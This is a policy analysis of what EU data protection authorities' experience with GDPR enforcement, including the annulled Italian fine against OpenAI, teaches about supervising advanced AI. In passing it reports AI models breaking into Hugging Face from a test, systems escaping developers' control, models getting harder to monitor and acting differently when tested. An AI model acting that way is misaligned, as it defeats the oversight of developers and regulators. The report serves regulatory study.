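# Lessons from data protection authorities for supervising advanced AI

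## What data protection authorities do, and what AI supervisors now have to do

A data protection authority (DPA) is an independent public body that enforces privacy law. Every EU country has at least one. Ireland's is the Data Protection Commission (DPC), Italy's is the Garante, and Germany has a federal authority and separate ones for its states. DPAs mainly enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018 and also covers companies outside the EU that target people there. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Controllers range from village sports clubs to hospitals, banks and large companies such as Meta.

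For eight years, data protection authorities have collected reports of data breaches, read companies' assessments of their own risks, and investigated some of the world's largest technology companies. Governments now want supervisors to do much the same for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents that run on them. The data protection authorities' record is long and fairly well documented, so it is worth studying, though it is less clear how much of it applies to AI.

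### The powers of a data protection authority

Article 58 of the GDPR gives every DPA the same set of powers, which *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025) groups as investigative, corrective and advisory. A company in trouble will mostly care that the authority can investigate it, order it to make changes and fine it. In an investigation, the authority can demand information, enter premises, and get access to the company's data and equipment. Its orders can range from bringing a practice into line with the law to deleting data or no longer using them.

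The GDPR sets two ceilings for fines. Breaches of its basic principles or of people's rights carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For duties such as reporting data breaches and writing risk assessments, the ceiling is €10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher. The duties that look most like AI safety rules mostly fall under the lower ceiling.

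Under the one-stop-shop, a company that operates across Europe has one lead authority for its cross-border cases instead of dealing with 27 authorities separately. The lead is the authority of the country where the company has its main EU establishment. The other authorities see its draft decision and can object. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads a large share of the biggest cases, which has led to long disputes over who decides.

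The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions. It publishes guidance and opinions, and when authorities cannot agree on a cross-border case, it settles the dispute with a binding decision. It does not fine companies itself. It is small, with a budget of €8.8 million and 47 staff, according to *Clarity in action*, its annual report for 2025.

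### Who supervises advanced AI at the end of 2026

The main AI supervisor in the EU is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It works under the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The Act distinguishes a model (the trained network) from a system (a product that runs on a model, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool). The two have different supervisors, and the rules for each start to apply on different dates.

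Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), a law firm summary, lists the Commission's powers: to request information and documents, to obtain access to models and evaluate them, to require corrective measures, and to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that these powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that refusing an information request is itself grounds for a fine. The strongest measures are in the AI Act's *Article 93* (European Commission), under which the Commission may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

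The power to evaluate models is broader than anything in the GDPR. Under the procedural rules in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for source code, model weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking, among other things, whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months.

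In urgent cases, the same rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, and the Commission must find that, at first glance, the provider has broken the law. Before imposing a fine in an ordinary case, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

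So far the public record consists mainly of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November a group of civil society organisations was still urging EU leaders to follow those requests with evaluations, market removal and fines, in an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

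The rules for supervising AI systems are more complicated. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It gives the AI Office sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. A developer's chatbot and the model underneath it therefore usually have the same supervisor. Exceptions apply to own-model systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and to some uses of own-model systems by police, border authorities and banks. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It can also bill a company that broke the rules for the cost of supervising it.

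Each member state designates national authorities to supervise other AI systems. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026), as EDPS, described the several roles of DPAs to members of the European Parliament. For some high-risk uses, in areas such as border management and justice, the Act requires a member state to choose its DPA or a body that meets the same conditions. Several countries have chosen to give their DPA a wider role. The EDPS supervises AI in the EU's own institutions. The EDPB has no part in enforcing the AI Act, although its members keep all their GDPR powers over AI systems that process personal data.

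National supervision is behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact was, though the deadline was August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The European Parliament and Council cited missing national authorities and unfinished technical standards among their reasons for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Rules for stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring, education and policing now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. These delays do not postpone the AI Office's powers over models.

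The United States has no federal equivalent. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI framework by September 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes, but three states have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train advanced AI models. All three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Only California's law, SB 53, has been in effect since January. New York opened a registration portal under its RAISE Act on 10 November, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027.

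According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), New York's rules cover companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's 3% ceiling on fines would be $300 million, a hundred times New York's maximum. A proposed successor bill, described in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), would add independent audits and more scrutiny of how companies develop models.

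### How the two jobs differ

A data protection authority supervises nearly every organisation, since even a shop with a customer list is a controller. It will never look closely at most of them. It hears about problems from complaints, breach reports and the press, and pursues a fraction of them. There are so few frontier AI developers that a supervisor can assign named staff to each and read everything they submit. Slow, expensive methods become practical, and methods that exist mainly to cope with volume, such as standard forms, become much less useful. But with only a handful of developers to compare, the supervisor will find it harder to learn what is normal than an authority that sees thousands of similar cases.

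The harms also differ. Privacy harm mostly lands on particular people, such as someone whose medical file leaks or who loses a loan because of a wrong record. Even when it affects millions, an authority can usually describe who they are and what happened to them. A single AI model may run inside thousands of products, so one fault can appear in all of them at once. The open letter in Uuk is about cyberattack capabilities and systems that escape their developers' control. Harm can also come before there is a product. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from what was supposed to be a test. A fine two years later may make another such event less likely, but it does little about the harm already done.

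AI supervisors also have less time to act. Meta rewrote the terms of service for Facebook and Instagram shortly before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, so that it could treat personalised advertising as part of its contract with users. The DPC announced fines totalling €390 million over this in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. The decision still mattered because behavioural advertising was still in use. An AI developer would have replaced the model in question several times in that period.

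A DPA mostly asks what a company did with data, and the answer is usually somewhere in contracts, logs and databases. An AI supervisor also has to ask what a model could do under conditions nobody has tried yet, and the developer may not know. The Commission's latest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Uuk also covers, include one about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Even with full access to the weights, somebody has to design the right test to answer such a question.

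A less discussed difference is that EU law requires DPAs to be independent of government, whereas the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also runs the EU's trade policy and is trying to interest the US in a global AI agreement. Being part of the Commission spares the AI Office most of the disputes between national authorities that slow down the one-stop-shop, but it also means that trade and diplomacy will play a part in any decision to restrict an American model.

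The contrast is weaker in the DPC's largest cases, which involve a few rich, mostly American companies with complicated products and good lawyers, similar to those the AI Office deals with. Evidence from these cases is probably more relevant to AI supervision than evidence from the thousands of small ones, even though the small ones supply most of the statistics.

### Five tests for borrowing a tool

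Whether a privacy regulator's tool would work for advanced AI depends on five questions. A tool can do well on some and badly on others.

1. Does information arrive in time? The relevant gap runs from the event to the moment when someone at the authority who understands it reads about it. A 72-hour deadline is fast for a data leak and may be slow for an agent that is still active. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, as 高 reports.

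2. Can the authority check it? Incident reports and risk assessments come from the company with the most to lose by being frank. The November open letter objects that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asks for the capacity to verify such things as computing power used and evaluation results. A tool passes this test if the authority has a realistic way of discovering that a statement is false.

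3. Can it act before harm spreads? Having the power on paper is only part of this. The AI Office can order interim measures against a model within its rules for urgent cases, but a national authority that asks it to look into a system may wait up to four months just to hear whether it will.

4. How much staff time does a case take? Suppose a proper review needs 200 working days, or roughly one person for a year. For 10,000 controllers that is absurd. For ten developers it is ten people, and if each developer releases four models a year it is forty, all of whom need to understand the models. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

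5. Does the action survive in court? Companies that face very large fines tend to appeal, and appeals are slow. The EDPB was a party to 15 cases before the EU's courts in 2025, and ten of them dated from 2023. Judges can cancel, reduce or increase the AI Office's fines. Hearings and access to the file protect a decision on appeal, but they take time, so this test often works against the third one. Interim measures are where the conflict is sharpest, because the authority has to act on a first-glance finding and defend it later.

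## Deciding which authority is responsible

An authority can use its powers only on the companies and conduct that the law assigns to it, so lawmakers first have to decide who is responsible for what. They can give the whole job to one central authority, as the AI Act does for general-purpose models. They can let many authorities each act on their own territory, roughly as the American states with frontier AI laws do now. Or they can pick one of many authorities to lead each case and put a board above it to settle disputes, as the GDPR does. This last approach has the longest record of the three, and a court in Rome recently showed how badly it can go wrong with an AI company.

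### How the one-stop-shop works

By default, each data protection authority is responsible for its own country. Under the one-stop-shop, a lead authority takes over when a company with an establishment in the EU processes personal data across borders. Processing counts as cross-border if the company carries it out through offices in several member states, or through a single office but with substantial effects on people in more than one member state.

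A company's lead authority depends on where it has its main establishment, so a nominal office in Dublin is not enough to make the Irish DPC the lead. For a company with several EU offices, the main establishment is normally its central administration in the EU. In February 2024 the EDPB concluded that this office counts only if the company decides there why and how it uses personal data, and the office has the power to have those decisions carried out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB Opinion on the Notion of "Main Establishment of a Controller"*. If a company makes all those decisions at an American headquarters, it has no main establishment in the EU and no lead authority, however many people it employs there.

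The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, typically those whose residents the case affects. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection" to the findings or the proposed measures. If nobody objects, the draft binds them all. If an authority objects, the lead can revise the draft and circulate it again. If the lead refuses to follow the objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB, which initially needs a two-thirds majority to decide it. The lead must then adopt a final decision that follows the board's ruling. Most of the years a case takes are spent on the investigation before the draft, for which the GDPR itself sets no deadline.

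The EDPB overruled the Irish DPC this way in a case about WhatsApp's transparency. The DPC would not follow other authorities' objections to its draft decision, so the EDPB required a much higher fine, which came to €225 million in August 2021, according to the marketing trade publication PPC Land (2026). In January 2025, the EU's General Court also ruled against the DPC for refusing to investigate part of a complaint about Meta, filed on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. A lead authority can therefore be overruled, but it can take nearly seven years.

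Other authorities can sometimes act without the lead. They can handle a case that concerns only an establishment in their own country or substantially affects only people there, and they can step in if the lead declines to take a case. Under the urgency procedure in Article 66, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people can also order provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. If it thinks final measures are urgent too, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision. Norway's authority took both steps in 2023 over Meta's behavioural advertising, and the EDPB extended the Norwegian ban to the whole European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The urgency procedure is probably the part of the design most worth copying for advanced AI, because it lets the authority that spots a danger act without waiting for the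 lead.

### The OpenAI case

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with no establishment in the EU. It therefore had no lead authority, and any national authority could investigate it. Italy's Garante acted first, temporarily banning ChatGPT in March 2023, and was the only authority to reach a final decision. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

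In its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali found that OpenAI could not show it had settled on a legal basis for training on personal data before the launch, because the first draft of its assessment was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after it. The Garante also found that OpenAI's privacy notices were unclear and that it did not check users' ages. When the Garante ordered an information campaign in 2023, OpenAI ran one without first agreeing the content with the regulator.

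The remaining violation shows how confusing it can be for a company to have no lead authority. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats and some of their account details. OpenAI reported this to the Irish DPC within the 72-hour limit, expecting the DPC to tell the other authorities. But OpenAI did not incorporate its Irish subsidiary until the following day. In the Garante's view, OpenAI should have notified the authorities in every country where the bug had affected users, including Italy, where it affected 440.

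On 15 February 2024 the DPC recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment in the EU. The Garante had opened formal proceedings three weeks earlier, and it imposed the fine more than eight months after the recognition.

The Garante addressed this problem in its decision by dividing the case by timing. It left ongoing matters to Ireland, such as whether OpenAI could justify its training by "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that does not require people's consent. It kept the breaches that had already ended, because it had been the competent authority when OpenAI committed them.

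The Court of Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) rejected that division. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision, including the campaign, and its reasons became public on 28 May.

The GDPR has no rule for a company that acquires an EU establishment during a case. The court therefore relied on the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), which it treated as authoritative but not binding. The French and Swedish authorities had asked the board when an authority's competence becomes fixed. They suggested several moments, from the arrival of a complaint to the final decision, and the board chose the final decision. Until then the lead authority can change, and if it does, every pending case moves to the new lead. The previous authority's actions remain valid, and the new one can use its evidence.

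The Garante argued that the opinion applied only to breaches that were still continuing. The board had written that the questions "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that long-running breaches are simply more likely to overlap with a company's move. It also did not matter that the breaches predated the Irish establishment, because the law had stayed the same and only the facts had changed.

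The judge also objected on practical grounds. People can argue at length about whether a breach has ended, and if competence depended on the answer, a court would have to examine the substance of a case just to decide whether the authority could bring it. Several authorities might also end up with parts of the same case, as had happened here. The Garante's position was weaker because other authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

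If the Garante had decided before 15 February 2024, OpenAI could not have used this argument. The authority had received the company's answers to its last questions on 20 November 2023.

### What the judgment left open

The court examined one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR or whether €15 million was a reasonable fine. It split the legal costs between the two sides, partly because the questions were new.

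The Court of Rome did not explain what Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) can now do. *Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026) argues that the court removed the case from Italy's authority without showing that any other authority could take it. Its reasoning is that a lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment, and OpenAI's conduct ended before any establishment existed. If this is right, no authority in Europe can punish OpenAI for what it did at the launch. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, instead treats the judgment as transferring the case to the DPC, which will presumably take up the alleged breaches.

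The EDPB's opinion partly supports both sides. It provides for pending cases to continue before the new lead authority, which makes little sense if that authority cannot decide them. But its main example of lead competence is an EU establishment that is responsible for the processing in question, and OpenAI's Irish company did not exist when ChatGPT launched. The law firm's reading seems more natural, because one of the board's aims was to avoid cases in which no authority considers itself the lead. Still, the DPC would have to defend that reading against OpenAI in court. Christakis and Monga think the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

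None of the other national investigations has led to a published final decision on ChatGPT's launch period. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states began investigating ChatGPT in 2023, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and the EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate them. The taskforce published only preliminary views, in May 2024. Theodore Christakis, who also wrote that account, recalls an official from another authority announcing soon after the Italian fine that its own OpenAI decision was ready and would appear imminently, but it had not appeared by March 2026.

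The Garante can appeal directly to Italy's supreme court. This June, the Corte di Cassazione (2026) heard a challenge to a Milan tribunal's judgment in another privacy case. That month, PPC Land described an appeal in the OpenAI case as still possible, but no report of one had appeared by early December.

Companies with no EU establishment now have a reason to think about when to open one. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer with no EU establishment. Christakis and Monga point out that if DeepSeek had an establishment recognised a month before the first fine, the Rome court's reasoning would take every pending case away from the authority that had prepared it. The EDPB tried to prevent abuse by requiring a company to prove that its establishment is real and meant to last, and authorities are supposed to check. That should stop letterbox companies,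 but not a company that opens a real office at a convenient time. The Rome court made no finding that OpenAI had deliberately timed its own establishment.

Lawmakers could prevent most of this with one clause. It could let an authority that has opened formal proceedings keep them for past conduct, or it could transfer the whole case to the new lead authority, including conduct from before that authority had any role. The AI Act needs such a clause too, because a company that switches its chatbot from its own model to a competitor's could move from the AI Office's supervision to a national authority's in the middle of an investigation.

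### One lead country or one central authority

One argument for concentrating work in one country is experience. An authority that deals with Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok for years learns how such companies work and what their lawyers will argue. It can also enforce its decisions more easily, as the EDPB notes, because the company has an establishment on its territory. Companies, in turn, get one answer instead of thirty. When authorities act separately, their output varies widely. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) reports that in 2024 Germany's authorities issued 416 fines, Spain's 281 and Italy's 140, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each.

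The drawback is that everyone depends on one authority, and on the country that funds it and appoints its leaders. PPC Land reports that Ireland accounted for €531 million of the €1.15 billion in GDPR fines across the EEA in 2025, nearly all of it from a single decision on TikTok. If that decision had slipped into 2026, the 2025 total would have been almost 50% lower.

Critics say Ireland's DPC fails to act on far too many cases. Zenner and Koomen cite Max Schrems, founder of the Austrian privacy group noyb, who says the DPC dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision and has never completed an inquiry into Google. According to noyb, Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had announced against major companies. Noyb is a campaign group that regularly fights the DPC, and the figure for fines mostly reflects how long appeals take, so these numbers are a poor measure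 of the authority's overall work. But they do show how much enforcement depends on a single authority.

In 2025 Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney as one of its three data protection commissioners. Sweeney had spent nearly eight years at Meta, in senior public policy jobs at Facebook and WhatsApp. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta on behalf of every EU country, but the other countries had no vote on the appointment. Their lack of a vote is a flaw in the design even if Sweeney turns out to be an excellent commissioner.

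The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models. The AI Office supervises every provider, so nobody has to determine a lead authority and providers gain nothing by moving to Dublin. OpenAI could not have escaped a fine from the AI Office by opening a subsidiary. Tech Policy Press' *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook* notes that national enforcement can take account of local circumstances. That matters less for a general-purpose model, which is much the same in Lisbon and Warsaw. Because there are only a few developers to supervise, one office can also get to know them well, which was the best argument for a lead authority. For models, central supervision looks clearly better than the one-stop-shop.

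Under the GDPR, if the DPC is too lenient, other authorities can object and the EDPB can overrule it. The AI Act gives them no comparable power over the AI Office. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but it cannot make the AI Office act.

Central supervision of models does not end divided responsibility either. OpenAI answers to the AI Office for its models and to the DPC for the personal data it trains them on. Zenner and Koomen count 171 EU digital laws and 315 EU-level bodies that implement or enforce them. Their example is TikTok's recommender system, which must satisfy four of these laws at once, each with its own supervisors and timetable. They write that even within the Commission, the AI Office and the teams that supervise large platforms have struggled to coordinate on deepfakes.

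### Independence

Article 52 of the GDPR requires data protection authorities to be independent. Their members may not seek or take instructions from anyone, and each member state must give its authority the staff and money to do its job. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection commissioner's term early.

Zenner and Koomen point out that no equivalent rule covers the Commission. They give two examples of what can follow, both from outside the AI Act. In 2025 the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, its law on dominant platforms, after American tariff threats. In early 2026 President Ursula von der Leyen personally delayed a fine over Google Search that the competition department had already prepared. More than thirty civil society organisations called this a capitulation to US pressure.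 Zenner and Koomen also worry that the Commission may never start some cases, which outsiders could not count, because it wants to avoid such pressure.

It is too early to know whether the AI Office will behave in the same way, but the largest developers it supervises are American.

EU law makes an independent alternative difficult. A Court of Justice judgment from 1958, *Meroni*, stops lawmakers from giving an EU agency broad freedom to make policy. They can delegate only executive tasks with precise limits. A 2014 judgment on the EU's financial markets authority relaxed this limit for powers that the law defines precisely. An agency could probably demand documents from an AI developer under these rules. Giving it the power to decide that a model is too dangerous for Europe would be harder, because that judgment involves wide discretion.

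To get around this, Zenner and Koomen propose converting an existing agency that now works on health and digital programmes into a Digital Enforcement Agency during the EU's 2028–2034 budget period. It would investigate and audit the largest platforms and the providers of general-purpose models, but would not become fully independent until the EU treaties were changed. The think tank CERRE has proposed a new European Digital Agency, modelled on the EU's banking supervision system, that could take over these powers. CERRE's members include several companies that such an agency would supervise.

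Legal independence would not be enough on its own. The DPC has it, and critics still accuse it of being too close to the companies. It may be more useful to ask which decisions need protection from politics. One can reasonably argue that people answerable to voters should decide whether to take a widely used American model off the European market, given how the US government might respond. That argument does not extend to deciding whether a developer reported an incident on time or what an evaluation found. A law could have independent staff investigate and publish their findings, and leave only the decision to withdraw a model to the Commission. The Commission could still back down, but it would have to overrule its own experts in public.

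### Privacy regulators and wider mandates

For AI systems outside the AI Office's remit, member states have to choose national authorities, and the data protection authorities wanted much of this work. In July 2024 the EDPB urged governments to consider them for many high-risk uses beyond those for which the Act already named them. It argued that they were independent, had experience with AI, and would often be involved anyway because so many AI systems process personal data. Some countries agreed and others did not. Zenner and Koomen think this split has made a confusing system worse. Italy gave the main roles to its agencies for digital administration and cybersecurity, both of which answer to the government. It passed over the Garante, which had put itself forward and had done more about AI than any other privacy regulator in Europe.

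One objection to choosing data protection authorities, raised by the legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz, is that a regulator with only privacy to protect weighs other interests badly. This could happen because people blame a privacy authority for data leaks but not for useful products that never reach Europe. Because the authority is independent, ministers also cannot tell it to give more weight to medical research or competition. Critics of the GDPR can cite Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who argued in September 2025 that it had raised European firms' data costs by about 20% compared with American ones. But that figure reflects the law as much as its enforcement, and a regulator with a broader mandate would still have to apply the same law.

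The authorities answer that the GDPR already makes them weigh other interests. Its preamble states that data protection is not an absolute right. Legitimate interest is itself a balancing test, and in December 2024 the EDPB accepted that AI developers can in principle rely on it. The Garante's decision against OpenAI supports this defence, because it faulted the company for failing to work out and document its justification in time and did not rule that training on personal data was illegal. Still, a privacy authority does the balancing, and nobody involved has the job of arguing for the competing interests.

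A supervisor concerned only with AI safety would have the same weakness. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software. Restricting it keeps it away from attackers, but also from the people who would use it to fix those flaws first. An authority that is held responsible only for incidents will pay more attention to the attackers. An authority with a wider mandate is more likely to consider both groups, but it is also more exposed to pressure over other issues. A tariff threat can affect what the Commission does about a technology company because the Commission has the widest mandate of all.

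Britain has tried to get some of the benefits of a wide mandate without merging its regulators. Its Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, now in its sixth year, brings together the authorities for privacy, competition, communications and financial services. They publish a joint work plan each year and keep their separate powers. Zenner and Koomen want an EU version, in which the EDPS would provide the secretariat and the Commission would chair without a vote. The EDPS already runs a similar group, which first met in January 2026 but has no legal basis.

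Forums where regulators coordinate can spot contradictions between them, but cannot force anyone to resolve them. For advanced AI, a narrow authority with a strict duty to consult might work better. Before restricting a model, it would send its draft decision to the cybersecurity and competition authorities and answer their objections in writing. A lead authority already has to do something close to this under the GDPR's one-stop-shop.

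## Staffing and funding the authority

Most data protection authorities have grown in recent years. Between 2020 and 2023, Ireland's DPC grew from 145 staff to 220 and France's CNIL from 225 to 288, according to figures that the EDPB (2023) collected from its members. Most authorities still say they are short of people. The work they drop first tends to be investigations they would have started on their own initiative, which a supervisor of advanced AI most needs to keep.

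### What DPA staff told the Fundamental Rights Agency

The most detailed evidence comes from *GDPR in practice* (2024), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Between June 2022 and June 2023, FRA interviewed 70 people from the authorities of all 27 member states. At most authorities it spoke separately to the head, to an official who works with other countries' authorities, and to an official in charge of complaints, investigations or sanctions.

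Interviewees from only six member states thought their authority had enough staff for its mandatory work. Others described backlogs, burnout, and colleagues who left within a year of joining. In two countries, the authority could not afford to inspect organisations nationwide. One official sent notaries to inspect instead, but often had to go anyway because the notaries did not know what to look for.

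FRA did not check these statements, and the interviewees had an obvious reason to exaggerate their lack of resources. At two authorities, legal officers said they could not open certain investigations for lack of resources, while their managers thought resources were sufficient. Evidence from governments is more convincing, because they would have to pay for any increase. Lithuania's justice ministry audited the country's DPA in 2021 and concluded that the DPA needed twice as many staff. Three studies for the Dutch justice ministry confirmed that the Dutch authority was in financial difficulty. At least some countries therefore have a real shortage, though the interviews cannot show how large it is.

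### Portugal, Austria and Ireland in 2025

Portugal's authority opened 2,037 investigations in 2025 and carried out 244 inspections, twice as many as the year before. It imposed two fines, totalling €47,000. In its annual report, which PPC Land (2026) summarises, the authority blames a lack of staff, especially people who know how to run penalty proceedings, and a procedure still done on paper. Companies must submit physical originals and duplicates, which staff digitise and return. The law is also unclear about which court hears an appeal against a fine, and the resulting delays can push a case past its time limit.

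The Portuguese authority ended 2025 with 36 staff, its highest number ever, after hiring 19 people and losing 11. It spent only €2.6 million of an initial budget of €3.7 million, so money cannot have been the only obstacle. It issued one fine for every 18 employees that year, while Spain's authority, with about 245 staff, issued more than one per employee in 2024. More staff would help, and so would the electronic procedure that the Portuguese authority proposed to parliament in September 2025.

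Austria's data protection authority is short of money. It had 53 employees and 19 administrative interns in 2024, according to EDRi's *Budget cuts incapacitate Austrian DPA* (2025). Interns count as material expenses in the Austrian budget and must leave after 12 months, so the authority keeps training people and losing them. After a further cut for 2026, it cannot replace most of the interns. It will open a case on its own initiative only if an outsider supplies concrete grounds to suspect a serious violation, and it will comment on draft laws only in exceptional cases. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups, and one of its members has joined noyb in complaining to the European Commission about the cuts, so its account is partisan. However, the authority announced the restrictions in its own newsletter.

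Ireland's Data Protection Commission is much better off. It ended 2025 with 295 staff and received €29.12 million for the year, including €19.36 million for pay, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Its funding rose by about €1 million, or less than 4%, from 2024, while new cases, which include requests for advice as well as complaints, rose by 45% to 16,160. Staff closed 11,734 cases, 12% more than the year before but over 4,000 fewer than they received.

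### How complaints crowd out investigations

Under Article 57 of the GDPR, a DPA has to handle every complaint and investigate it "to the extent appropriate". A person who hears nothing for three months can take the authority to court, but nobody can sue over an investigation the authority never opened. Managers who are short of staff therefore have good reason to move people to complaints, and many of the officials who spoke to FRA said this had happened. Austria's authority has now made this official policy.

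Complaints are a poor guide to serious harm, because people complain about what they can see. In Ireland, 42% of complaints in 2025 were about requests for copies of personal data. Most of these arose from some other dispute, such as a conflict with an employer or poor customer service. The Data Protection Commission sent staff to 13 businesses that had ignored a complaint or a request, including restaurants and a doctor's surgery. Officials told FRA that they would rather spend more time on hospitals, telecommunications companies and hidden practices online. "People can't complain about that because they don't know at all," one said.

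This applies even more to advanced AI. Users can report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but they usually can't tell whether a model behaves differently when its developer is testing it.

Chatbots have made the problem worse. The Data Protection Commission reports that many people used AI to write their complaints in 2025, which made the paperwork longer and more complicated. The tools often produce inaccurate or invalid requests, so staff have to work out what the person wants.

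The data protection authority in the German state of Lower Saxony received 4,022 complaints in 2025, about 70% more than in 2024. One reason, according to DataAgenda's *Newsbox Datenschutz* (2026), a German trade newsletter, is that when people ask a chatbot about a possible violation, it also drafts a complaint for them. A one-sentence grievance becomes three pages with legal citations, deadlines and sometimes invented case numbers. The newsletter also welcomes part of the change, because people who could not write in official German or pay for advice can now exercise their rights.

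Neither authority has published an estimate of how much of the rise is due to AI. But writing a complaint now takes almost no effort, so the number of complaints will probably keep rising, and each one still takes about as much work to answer as before.

### Triage and discretion

Better sorting of complaints helps. In Ireland, only 3,385 of 16,160 new cases went on to formal complaint handling. Staff can often settle the others by explaining the law or contacting the organisation. Denmark's authority mapped its procedures, removed wasted steps, and cut processing times from two to four years in 2015 to less than a year in 2022. It used some of the time saved for advice and prevention. Spain's authority requires complainants to use an online form and a digital ID, and uses automated procedures to sort complaints by severity. Several authorities group similar complaints and investigate them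 together. FRA collected these practices without testing them, so the evidence that they work comes mainly from the authorities themselves.

The law lets an authority refuse complaints that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but in January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a large number of complaints from one person is not enough to make them excessive. The authority must also show that the person is abusing the right to complain. The man in that case had filed 77 complaints with the Austrian authority in about 20 months. Someone with a real grievance can therefore use a chatbot to file many complaints without breaking the rules.

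An AI supervisor needs permission to leave some complaints without an individual decision, and the AI Act mostly grants it. A national authority must take complaints about AI systems into account in its supervision, which is a much weaker duty than the GDPR's. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can also send the AI Office a reasoned complaint about the model's provider. The supervisor can log every complaint, look for patterns and choose its cases. Lawmakers could also reserve a fixed share of investigators for cases that the authority opens itself, so that they cannot be reassigned when complaints surge.

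Denmark's DPA uses complaints and breach reports to decide which organisations to examine. A Danish official warned the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights against just targeting those that report the most breaches, since they may just be good at reporting. It might be more useful to examine organisations that never report any. A supervisor with ten AI developers to watch would quickly notice if one stopped reporting.

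### Technical specialists

A shortage of technical staff is worse than a shortage of case handlers, which mainly causes delay. Without enough technical staff, the authority may close a case on time but base its decision on a false belief.

The most recent count of specialist technology investigators covering most of Europe appears to be from Brave (2020), the maker of a privacy-focused web browser, two years after the GDPR took effect. Only six national authorities had more than ten such investigators, and seven countries had just one or two, according to The Irish Times' *Data protection offices need proper resources now more than ever*. ITPro's *Understaffed data regulators putting GDPR at risk of collapse* reported that Germany's authorities together had 101, or 29% of the European total, which implies a total of roughly 350. The numbers have probably risen since, but in FRA's interviews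 officials from almost ten countries still said they had too few IT experts, and one authority had two.

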